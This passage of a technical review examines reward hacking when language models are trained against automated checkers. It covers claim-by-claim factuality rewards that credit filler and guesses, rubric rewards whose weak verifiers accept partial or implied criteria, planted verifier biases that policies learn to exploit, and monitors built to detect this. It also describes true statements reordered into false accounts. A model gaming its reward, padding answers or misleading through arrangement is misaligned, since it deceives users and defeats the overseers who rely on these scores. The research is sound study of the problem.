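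The size of the change is also puzzling, because at $\lambda = 0.01$, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. The bonus may have pushed the policy towards general statements, which then raised the reward through the precision term. Variation between training runs could also explain part of the change, since the ablation has only one figure for each reward and no error ranges.

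More predictably, the heavy detail bonus raised unsupported claims to 17.0, compared with 10.8 with no bonus. For an answer with 30 of 40 claims supported, the heavy bonus lowers the break-even probability for a new claim from 73% to about 65%, so more guesses are worth making.

In a similar comparison, Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on FActScore alone, and its win rates against its starting point were about 30% on LongFact and Factory. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised them to 70.3% and 61.5%, whereas rewarding more claims had lowered the win rate in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The extra claims may have filled real gaps in the answers of Li and colleagues' model, whose recall on LongFact had stayed at about 0.41, while Chen and colleagues' model was already giving 30 supported claims per answer. The judge may also simply have favored longer answers.

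A win rate can't distinguish these explanations, and it is also a poor guide to accuracy. In another of Li and colleagues' runs, the factual reward came only from a checklist of facts that the original model was known to be able to state. The judge preferred the resulting answers 95.0% of the time on LongFact and 81.5% on Factory, although precision fell slightly on LongFact and by almost five points on Factory.

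### An attempt to repeat the results

Amatya and colleagues first reran each of the five methods in its original setup. They did not fully reproduce any of the published results, but they did reproduce some of the gains. FactAlign trains on answers and sentences labelled as desirable or undesirable. Its released model made 12.0 unsupported claims per answer, compared with 14.7 for its starting model, and 32.4 supported claims, compared with 30.5. FLAME, which trains on preference pairs, improved factual precision on biographies by 2.6 points over ordinary preference training, less than half the published gain. The researchers did not reproduce the finding that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness.

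They then trained all five methods on the same Llama model that Chen and colleagues had used. None produced a substantial gain in factuality. For Chen and colleagues' reward, the results on long answers were:

| Measure | Biographies, before | Biographies, after | Alpaca-Fact, before | Alpaca-Fact, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 35.1% | 34.2% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Precision, crediting only relevant claims | 28.3% | 30.1% | 49.1% | 47.1% |
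| Supported claims | 12.0 | 10.1 | 19.9 | 17.6 |
| Supported and relevant claims | 10.6 | 9.0 | 15.9 | 13.2 |

Alpaca-Fact consists of fact-seeking instructions from the AlpacaEval set. Chen and colleagues had reported gains in precision of about 20 points on both benchmarks.

The reproduction used much less training, however. It ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward hardly moved, from 0.704 over the first 80 steps to 0.718 over the last 80. Amatya and colleagues accept that the run tests a tenth of the training budget and not the method itself. It also provides little evidence about what happens when a policy is trained hard against a claim checker, because a policy whose reward barely rose had little chance to learn how to exploit the checker.

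### Did training add filler?

Filler was common among the methods that answered at length, with 178 to 223 of each method's 490 biographies containing at least one filler claim. With Chen and colleagues' reward function, biographies with more filler also received higher rewards.

In extreme cases, the first term of the reward gave high scores to answers that didn't describe the person asked about. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. This scored 0.93. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84. These answers came from a first run that omitted the relevance term, but that term could have added only 0.1 to the score of a better answer.

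The reproduction shows that this reward gives credit for filler and that the model produces enough filler for training to reinforce, but it doesn't show that training increased the filler. Average filler per answer, measured as all supported claims minus relevant supported claims, fell from 1.4 claims to 1.1 on biographies. On Alpaca-Fact it rose from 4.0 to 4.4, or from 20% to 25% of supported claims. Both changes are small. With this reward, 36% of biographies contained some filler, which is at the bottom of the range for the four methods that answered at length.

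The model's honesty changed most clearly during fine-tuning. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the original Llama model declined to answer 81% of the time and was wrong 15% of the time. After fine-tuning on Chen and colleagues' selected answers, it declined 42% of the time and was wrong 53% of the time. Reinforcement learning made almost no further difference. The prompt that produced those answers had asked for as many specific details as possible, and choosing the most precise of ten such answers doesn't teach a model when to decline.

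Rewarding refusals can distort a score in the opposite direction. KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The expected reward for an attempt is $3p - 1$, where $p$ is the chance of being right, so attempting an answer is better only if $p$ exceeds two-thirds. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released model's refusals rose from 10% to 93% and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that figure leaves out refusals.

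### How reliable the checkers are

Two of the reproduction's authors labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Both judged that 24 of these were not claims. Where the two agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

VeriScore's precision figures are therefore probably too low. That is reassuring when measuring accuracy but more worrying in training, because about a third of the rejected claims did have support, and a policy loses reward for each one. A verifier is more likely to miss facts about a little-known person than general facts about garden designers, so its errors may strengthen the incentive to use filler, although the audit did not test this.

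The relevance labels had a similar weakness. Annotators confirmed 99% of the claims labelled relevant but only 55% of those labelled irrelevant, even though they were told to choose "irrelevant" when unsure. The filler counts are therefore best treated as upper limits.

Changing the source of evidence affected the scores more than changing the training method. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points, because the articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward had scored slightly below the original model with web search, but it scored significantly above it with Wikipedia. An article about one person will rarely support general facts about that person's profession, so this check is also a rough test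 of relevance. The result favours the reward, but it comes from a single short training run.

Another weakness of scores that include recall is that a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. Song and colleagues set the quota $K$ at the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers, while *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models could shift the combined score for identical answers by more than 0.1. The only significant gain they found for Chen and colleagues' reward was 0.017, on biographies after removing irrelevant claims, and it disappeared when they recalculated $K$. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the number of supported claims directly.

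### Can a relevance judge fix the reward?

The third term of Chen and colleagues' reward is meant to counter filler, and their results support it. Adding it to the precision reward raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. Amatya and colleagues measured no benefit when they added it to their own run, but they trained so little that they could easily have missed one.

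The relevance bonus deters filler least where filler raises the rest of the score most. With 12 of 25 claims supported, adding six supported filler claims raises the first term by 0.101, slightly more than the relevance bonus of 0.1. A policy would therefore gain from adding them even if they turned a certain win into a certain loss. With 30 of 40 claims supported, adding five such claims raises the total score only if it reduces the chance of winning by less than 29 percentage points. The bonus may therefore discourage filler in answers about familiar subjects but fail to do so in answers about obscure people.

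Developers could increase $\mu$, but they would then depend more on an overall judgement of the original answer, with its headings, bold type and confident tone. The judge's instructions mention length but not formatting, and the tests of judging prompts described earlier suggest that instructions alone would not make the judge neutral. GPT-4o also judged the answers in their original style in the final evaluation, so some of the recovery in the win rate could be due to better presentation. Chen and colleagues report no measure of formatting that would rule this out.

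The judge can also offset some of the checker's penalty for invented detail. One more unsupported claim lowers the score by about 0.017 in either of the two example answers. An impressive but unverifiable figure, which the judge is instructed not to check, more than makes up for that loss if it raises the chance of winning the comparison by more than 17 percentage points.

One improvement would be to rewrite both answers in a neutral style before the judge compares their relevance, while the claim checker still uses the original wording. Combining the two protocols this way would let each cover part of the other's weakness. Nobody seems to have trained a model this way.

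Another option is to reward only claims that are both relevant and supported, as Amatya and colleagues suggest. If irrelevant claims still counted towards $T$, the five filler claims in the earlier example would lower the first term to 0.39, just as five invented claims would. But if the relevance labels were as unreliable as those in the audit, the policy would also lose reward for including useful background, and might learn to leave it out.

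Even perfect relevance labels would not help the shopper with the watch, because the 30-metre rating is true and relevant to a question about swimming. Catching the missing warning requires a list of what a good answer should contain, which a rubric provides.

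## Reinforcement learning against a checklist of criteria

In the rubric reward studied by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, each criterion has a weight $w_k$, which is negative for things an answer should avoid. A verifier decides whether the criterion holds for the answer ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$), and the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

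For the question about swimming with the watch, a short rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | True selling points only | Selling points and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the 30-metre rating excludes swimming | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| States the water-resistance rating | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites a test that never took place | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 2/5 = 0.4 | 5/5 = 1 |

The answer in the third column mentions the rating, the leather strap and the warranty. The claim checker gave it a perfect score, but under the checklist it earns nothing for the strap or the warranty and loses three out of five points for leaving out the warning.

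This reward can still go wrong in two ways. In a verifier error, the verifier gives credit for something the answer doesn't contain, such as accepting "take care around water" as a statement that the rating excludes swimming. In a rubric gap, the verifier applies every criterion correctly, but the list omits something that matters. An answer could include the warning, add that the watch is safe in a hot shower, and still score 1.

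### Weak and strong verifiers

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed their experiment to separate the two problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated criteria. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one.

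A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers against the same criteria, but its verdicts were not used in training. Before training, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak verifier agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and was more likely to wrongly accept a criterion than to wrongly reject one.

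To measure how much of the policy's progress came from verifier errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. Let $N_k = 1$ if the training verifier credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $J_k = 1$ if all three panel judges reject it. The exploitation rate is

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

with the sums running over all the criteria for 300 test prompts. If the verifier newly credits criteria worth 100 points and the whole panel rejects 40 points' worth, the rate is 40%. Since a single dissenting judge is enough to keep a criterion out of the numerator, Mahmoud and colleagues regard the measured rates as lower bounds.

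| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise also occurred in larger models. With the weak medical verifier, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose about 25 points.

The exploitation rate measures recent gains, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the reward is undeserved. The rate may also rise because, once a policy has made most of its real improvements, a larger share of newly credited criteria are borderline ones that are credited at some checkpoints and not others. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the strong-verifier runs show no similar increase.

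Training against the weak verifier improved the answers at first. The panel's reward for the medical policy rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the weak verifier's score kept rising. This is the over-optimization curve again, though the policy still ended better than it began, at least on the rubric's criteria.

Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Under the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper reports a loss of a quarter, but the scores it lists give 19%.) Under the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at step 450.

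The panel is made of language models, and it isn't clearly better than the strong verifier at matching human judgments. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, the panel members and the strong verifier all scored between 79 and 82 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with the experts, and the weak verifier scored about 75. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once. The large difference between weak and strong verifiers is convincing anyway, but small differences between checkpoints may not be.

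### What verifiers wrongly accept

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the verifier credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups. The watch examples below are invented.

| Error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the rating and its limits, and the answer gives only the rating |
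| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Best kept for everyday wear" counts as a warning against swimming |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Any remark about water resistance counts as an explanation of the pressure test |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the answers that verifiers already misjudged, without finding a new way to exploit them.

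None of these errors depends on an attractive style, since a verifier can mistake a vague remark for a specific fact even in plain prose. Splitting compound criteria would help with the first error. The other two call for a verifier that reads more strictly, and verifiers vary widely in how strictly they read. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, reports that 18 judge models had a balanced accuracy of 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, where guessing would give 50%.

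### A higher score and a worse answer

A better verifier did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong verifier and compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. Neither method produced a tie on 432 of the prompts, and on 304 of those the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the original without it.

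Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

All three judges found that completeness had improved and that correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined. The original model also won more often than the trained one in the other three runs. A strong verifier reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Verifier errors therefore explain only part of the decline.

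The makeup of the rubrics may explain the rest. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria by what they check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind, by weight, to 42.5%, while the share for the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Criteria for safety disclaimers gained the most, rising from 25.6% to 60.4%. The right fact is much harder to add than a disclaimer, and criteria that check for a particular fact gained only 12.5 points, though they carried about half the weight.

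The policy also had a reason to write more because it had no access to the rubric, so its answers could not be tailored to the criteria. Suppose a statement has probability $p$ of satisfying a criterion of weight $w$, in a rubric with total weight $W$. If no criterion penalizes the statement, including it adds $pw/W$ to the expected reward, which is positive for any $p > 0$. The precision term in Chen and colleagues' claim-by-claim reward set a break-even probability, below which adding a claim lowered the expected score. A rubric that only lists things to include has no such threshold, so each plausible statement raises the expected reward until the answer reaches its length limit.

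When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical rubric in the untrained model's prompt, its answers earned 0.75 from the panel, about twice the best score the weak-verifier run reached without the rubric in its prompt. The model could already write most of what the criteria required, but without seeing them it had to guess what to include.

Over the course of training, answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. The number of false claims may have grown only because the total did. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training and found that satisfying more of the criteria for included content correlated with the number of claims (0.44) and the number of false claims (0.20), but hardly at all with the share of claims that were false (−0.01).

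This makes the fall in factual correctness weak evidence that training made the policy more willing to say false things. The judges' scale counted errors, so an answer with one or two errors scored 5 points and an answer with three or four scored 3. An answer with one error in 20 claims would get a 5, and an answer with three errors in 60 claims would get a 3, though both have an error rate of 5%. The lower rating isn't unfair, because a patient who acts on the whole answer is worse off with three errors than with one.

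Sometimes a rubric gap rewards a false claim directly. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests automatically generated rubrics on questions that the available evidence can't settle, so an honest answer has to say that it can't. In one recorded example, an answer that claimed a definite but unverifiable 0.0% probability of prevention scored 64 points more than the honest one. Neither a plainer style nor a more careful reading of the rubric would lower that answer's score. This single example involved no training, so it shows that the incentive can exist but not how often a policy would learn from it.

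### Are judges without a rubric a better standard?

Judges who see only the question and two answers can notice problems that nobody put on the checklist. But this kind of judge also tends to favor length and markdown, which is the reason for style-neutral rating.

The familiar biases should have favoured the trained model, whose answers were nearly three times as long, but the judges preferred the original. However, the judges' instructions worked against the trained model. They had to score conciseness and relevance before giving an overall rating, and the prompt told them to score an answer listing many items with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. That instruction is sensible, but it penalises the fault that the trained answers were suspected of having. Mahmoud and colleagues could have checked the result by dropping the instruction, or by rewriting both answers in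 the same style and at the same length, but they report neither.

The preference was much weaker on HealthBench questions, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to penalties. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on these questions, and the two methods disagreed in the same direction on 33% of prompts (237 of 718), compared with 70% before.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage uses the detailed criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Appropriateness is therefore independent of both the training rubric and a judge's general impression. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

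In one conversation, a parent wrote "My baby has a fever", and the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another, the advice to call emergency services first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. The failure is partly one of presentation, since the essential advice may be present but hard to find. A rewriter that kept every claim in order would not fix this.

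The two rubric-free judges in the same study disagreed enough that there is good reason not to rely on just one. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did in 94%. In science, the figures were 1% for DeepSeek and 90% for GPT. At least one judge must be responding to something other than quality, but the comparison doesn't show which. Both judges preferred the trained model more often than not on dialogue and creative writing, so rubric training doesn't always make answers worse.

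The evidence that something went wrong is therefore strong in medicine, where different judges and separately written criteria agree, but inconclusive in science. However, language models did all the scoring in both studies, and no physician has yet scored these answers against the physicians' criteria.

### The trouble with adding up criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave out important failures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to adding up criteria, which lets a policy make up for a missing decision with several easy extras. In that study, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. A paraphrase changed it by about one point. Naming an additional checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only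 0.9. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test had almost no effect.

Going by those four numbers, a policy has an incentive to persuade through content but gets very little reward for wording. It gains reward by mentioning more things and loses hardly any by omitting the one that matters.

Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only when the whole group holds. If $q_i = 1$ when an answer complies with criterion $i$ and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, the reward becomes

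$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

In the watch example, grouping the rating with the exclusion means an answer earns nothing for stating the rating alone. The score of the answer with only true selling points drops from 0.4 to 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 is for not citing an invented test. This addresses the earlier objection to additive scores, that a claim can be harmless when stated with a particular fact and misleading without it.

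Grouping the criteria while keeping their original wording raised appropriateness after training from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting each group as one description, with a condition that cancels its credit, raised it to 36.8. Asking the judge for one score on the whole checklist gave 36.7, so strict grouping may matter less than not scoring every item separately. All three results are far below the untrained model's 54.1. Extra material still earned points across groups, and answers grew to more than three times their original length.

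Length alone doesn't account for the decline. Halving the response limit made the answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. A KL divergence penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning much.

Appropriateness also fell early in the retrained models, from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy was still improving on its rubric at that stage, even with the weak verifier. The experiments used different models, so the step counts aren't strictly comparable, but a reference evaluation that overlooks the same problems as the rubric could easily miss a decline that has already begun.

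### Planting a bias in the verifier

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a verifier has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding one themselves. Their policy, Qwen3-4B, received the reward

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer. The four features were certain words, a rigid format, warm closing phrases and praise of the answer itself. The researchers tried each on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and recorded the clean score and the bonus separately.

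The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to when the two rewards had separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in answers that did the task well and below 1 if it was less common.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Start of exploitation | Odds ratio |
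|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrases | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |

Within each task, the policy found a feature sooner when it tended to accompany good answers. Six runs are few, but the pattern fits the earlier argument that correlations in the starting policy matter. Policies may therefore soon learn to exploit content features such as precise figures and plentiful detail, since these probably accompany good answers. In the two runs without exploitation, Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced the feature too rarely to learn that it was rewarded, which supports the hope that elaborate deception will be slow to emerge.

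The late discoveries were the most harmful. Ordinary rubric training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1, below the untrained model, and training with the other two bonuses resulted in scores of 43.2 and 44.4.

Every planted feature concerned wording, format or tone, so rewriting answers in a neutral style before judging should remove most of the bonus. Nobody has tried this in the testbed, which would suit the missing experiment on style normalization. Researchers could plant a second bonus for invented but precise figures, rewrite every answer before the judges see it, and measure whether the figures spread faster once warm phrases no longer raise the score. The clean score would need a separate accuracy check, because "clean" means only that no one added a bonus to it, and the Qwen model behind it has its own biases.

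Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation without seeing the clean score. It estimated a starting point for all six runs, mostly close to the reference, while a simpler monitor that read samples from fixed steps missed three. Recurring phrases are fairly easy to find by comparing early and late answers. The researchers acknowledge that the approach may not work for subtler changes in meaning. A gradual loss of inconvenient facts would be one such change.

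### Leaving out criteria at random

A fixed rubric lets a policy earn the same easy points at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by ignoring a random selection of criteria each time the policy trained on a prompt. They scored all 16 answers sampled for the prompt on the same remaining criteria, which kept the scores comparable, and used the full rubric for the final evaluation. The method needs no additional calls to the judge.

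They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, scored the models on different questions with different rubrics, taken from the hard part of HealthBench and from ResearchQA, a set of research questions. These results are for the largest model, and the late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

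| Share of criteria dropped | HealthBench, peak | HealthBench, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the best score a policy reached, but it slowed the decline afterwards. It also reduced the share of criteria that the verifier accepted and the reference judge rejected, from 37% to about 30% on ResearchQA. Dropping about 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse score late in training than dropping none.

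On ResearchQA, ordinary training stopped at its peak would have scored 67.5, compared with 57.4 for continued training with dropout. Finding the peak requires a trusted reference judge, in this case Claude, which cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who can't afford regular checks, but it doesn't make long training against a weak verifier safe.

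Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once. The exception was a model with 4 billion parameters, trained with half the medical criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2 late in training and a second scored 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so the headline gain of three points disappeared on the second run. The larger gains on ResearchQA are more believable, but they also come from single runs.

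The same problem affects a refinement called Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together so that a near-duplicate can't keep rewarding the same shortcut. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of field and model size that the paper compares. The largest gain relies on the weaker of the two repeated runs. In the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, with 26.2 against 25.1 for Block Dropout.

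Some of the behaviour that dropout discouraged concerned presentation. Late in ordinary science training, every answer ran to the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists. The rubrics had encouraged this. One medical rubric requires a section titled exactly "Upper Age Limit" and the phrase "ligament laxity", and a science rubric requires at least four numbered sections. Criterion-by-criterion scoring is therefore not neutral about presentation, and a rewriter that removed the headings would make good answers fail those criteria. Developers who want to combine rewriting with this kind of scoring would have to delete such criteria first.

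Dropout also can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes this objection to training-time remedies in general and proposes repairing rubrics before training begins. Another option is to revise the penalties as the policy changes.

Dropout may also weaken the criteria that matter most. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the average verdict in its group of sampled answers. If training drops each criterion with probability $f$, the answer's advantage over its group, before rescaling, has a variance of

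$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

The noise is greatest when an answer's lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. This discourages shortcuts aimed at a single criterion, as intended, but it also affects the warning about swimming, which is itself a single criterion with a large weight. In the steps where dropout removes that criterion, an answer without the warning does as well as one with it. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout, but they haven't tested this.

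## True statements arranged into a false account

Claim checkers can also miss a false story told entirely in true sentences. Suppose that Lena's watch stopped and she asked the seller for a refund. The seller refused, so she took the watch to a repairer, who opened the case. An assistant with access to the records writes:

> Lena took her watch to a repairer. The repairer opened the case. The watch stopped. Lena asked for a refund.

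Most readers will conclude that the repairer broke the watch. The records support each sentence, so the claim-by-claim score is 4 out of 4. A neutral rewrite that kept the sentences in order would change nothing, because they are already plain.

### How the MontageLie stories were made

Zheng, Lapata and Pan tested this weakness with a benchmark called MontageLie, which they describe in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025). They started from 1,303 source documents, either transcripts of television episodes or passages from books, each with a summary. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list. They measured the amount of shuffling as

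$$D = \frac{\text{pairs of events in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of events. Lena's story has four events and therefore six pairs. Four of the pairs are in the wrong order, so $D$ is 0.67.

GPT-4o-mini wrote four false stories from each summary, with $D$ at 0.80–0.90, 0.55–0.65, 0.30–0.40 and 0.05–0.15. Stories in the last range are the hardest to detect because their events are nearly in the right order. The model wrote each story one event at a time, with instructions to treat each new event as happening after everything already written. When it received the whole shuffled list at once, it often failed to keep the shuffled order.

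In an example from Zheng and colleagues, Mike's violence came before his breakup with Amy and her outing with John. The reordered version puts the outing first, which makes it look like the cause of the violence.

Two people checked 200 of the false stories. At every level of difficulty, they found the events unchanged in at least 98% of stories and the overall meaning changed in at least 96%.

### Which evaluators noticed

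Each evaluator scored how well a text matched its source. The results are AUC scores, the percent chance that a correct text outscores a false one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Evaluator | What it compares with the source | Most shuffled | Least shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | The whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
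| AlignScore | One sentence at a time | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | One fact at a time | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighbouring words | 54.6 | 54.6 | 54.7 |

The two rows with GPT-4o-mini give the fairest comparison. The model did moderately better than chance when it read the whole text. When FActScore used it to check separate facts, the average fell by almost 14 points, to chance. FActScore gave high scores to both true and false stories.

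AlignScore's small lead over chance may not come from detecting the order. ROUGE-2, which only counts shared word pairs, did almost as well. People wrote the original summaries and a model wrote the false stories, so small differences in wording may have helped both methods.

Larger Qwen3 models did better than smaller ones when they read the whole text, and current judges may exceed all of these scores. But a stronger verifier would not help FActScore, because FActScore already rates each separate fact correctly.

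### Keeping the relations between claims

More careful splitting should catch some of these errors. If the assistant had written "the watch stopped after the repairer opened it", the word "after" would make the false order an explicit claim. The annotation guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) require a split to preserve causal, temporal, comparative and conditional relations. *VeriFact* (2025) uses several judge models to flag extracted facts that have lost their context, and then repairs those facts.

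The reader infers the "after" in Lena's story, so the text contains none to preserve when it is split into claims. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it covered guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It adds that even a split that preserves truth might lose what the original implied.

Zheng and colleagues therefore propose an evaluator, DoveScore, that checks order separately. It divides a text into events and descriptions, checks each against the source, and then sorts the correct events twice, once as the source orders them and once as the text does. The score is

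$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\,(1-D) + (1-\alpha)\,S_D$$

where $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, $D$ is the disagreement between the two orders, and $\alpha$ is the share of the text's facts that are events. Lena's story has only events, all of them supported, so its score is $1 - 0.67$, or 0.33.

With GPT-4o-mini, DoveScore averaged 65.3 on MontageLie, nearly 15 points above FActScore but only one point above the same model given the whole text. DoveScore still rated a correct text below a false one about a third of the time. On the least shuffled stories, it scored 57.9, slightly below either whole-text judge in the table.

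The formula helps explain why small changes are hard to catch. A story with 20 events has 190 pairs of events, so swapping two neighbouring events lowers the order score by only about half a percent. The penalty is the same whether the swap reverses cause and effect or just changes the order of two unrelated errands. Even a few mistakes by the fact checker or the sorter can hide such a small difference.

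A policy trained on DoveScore could also reduce the penalty by adding descriptions. Four true ones in Lena's story, such as the colour of the strap, would halve $\alpha$ and double the score to 0.67, even though the story would still blame the repairer.

An account can also put events in the right order and still imply the wrong cause. DoveScore would not penalize the earlier example of the redesigned seal and the fall in returns. It could penalize an honest account that uses a flashback, unless the sorter orders events by when they happened rather than by where they appear in the text.

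### False accounts that nobody asked for

A model was instructed to write Zheng and colleagues' stories, and no policy received a reward for them, so they don't show that training would lead a policy to write such texts. The stories are all in English and retell fictional or literary plots, which depend on the order of events more than most answers to shoppers do.

Models can make a related error even when they aren't trained against the rating. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang, 2024) found that open models such as Llama-chat mix true facts about different people or things into one false paragraph, for instance when names are ambiguous. FActScore overrated these paragraphs because each fact has support somewhere. A version of the score that accounts for the ambiguity was more than 10% lower for four widely used models.

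Accidental mixtures of true statements are more of a concern in training than elaborate plots to deceive, because ordinary models already produce them. Chiang's results do not show whether a claim-by-claim reward would make these mixtures more common. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that accurate material can lead language-model agents to false beliefs too.

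### What a checker needs to notice an omission

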